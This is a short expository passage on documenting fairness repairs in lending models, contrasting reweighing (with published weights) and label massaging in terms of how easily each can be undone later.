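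Repairs also need documentation. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard sheet for each repair method. According to its sheet for reweighing, the method suits any model that can accept weights, and the weights depend on both the protected attribute and the label. A lender should also publish the weights in a separate column, next to the original labels. If someone later finds the bank statements and learns that B's true rate was 54%, they can remove the weights and start again. After massaging, they could start again only if the lender had kept a copy of the original labels.
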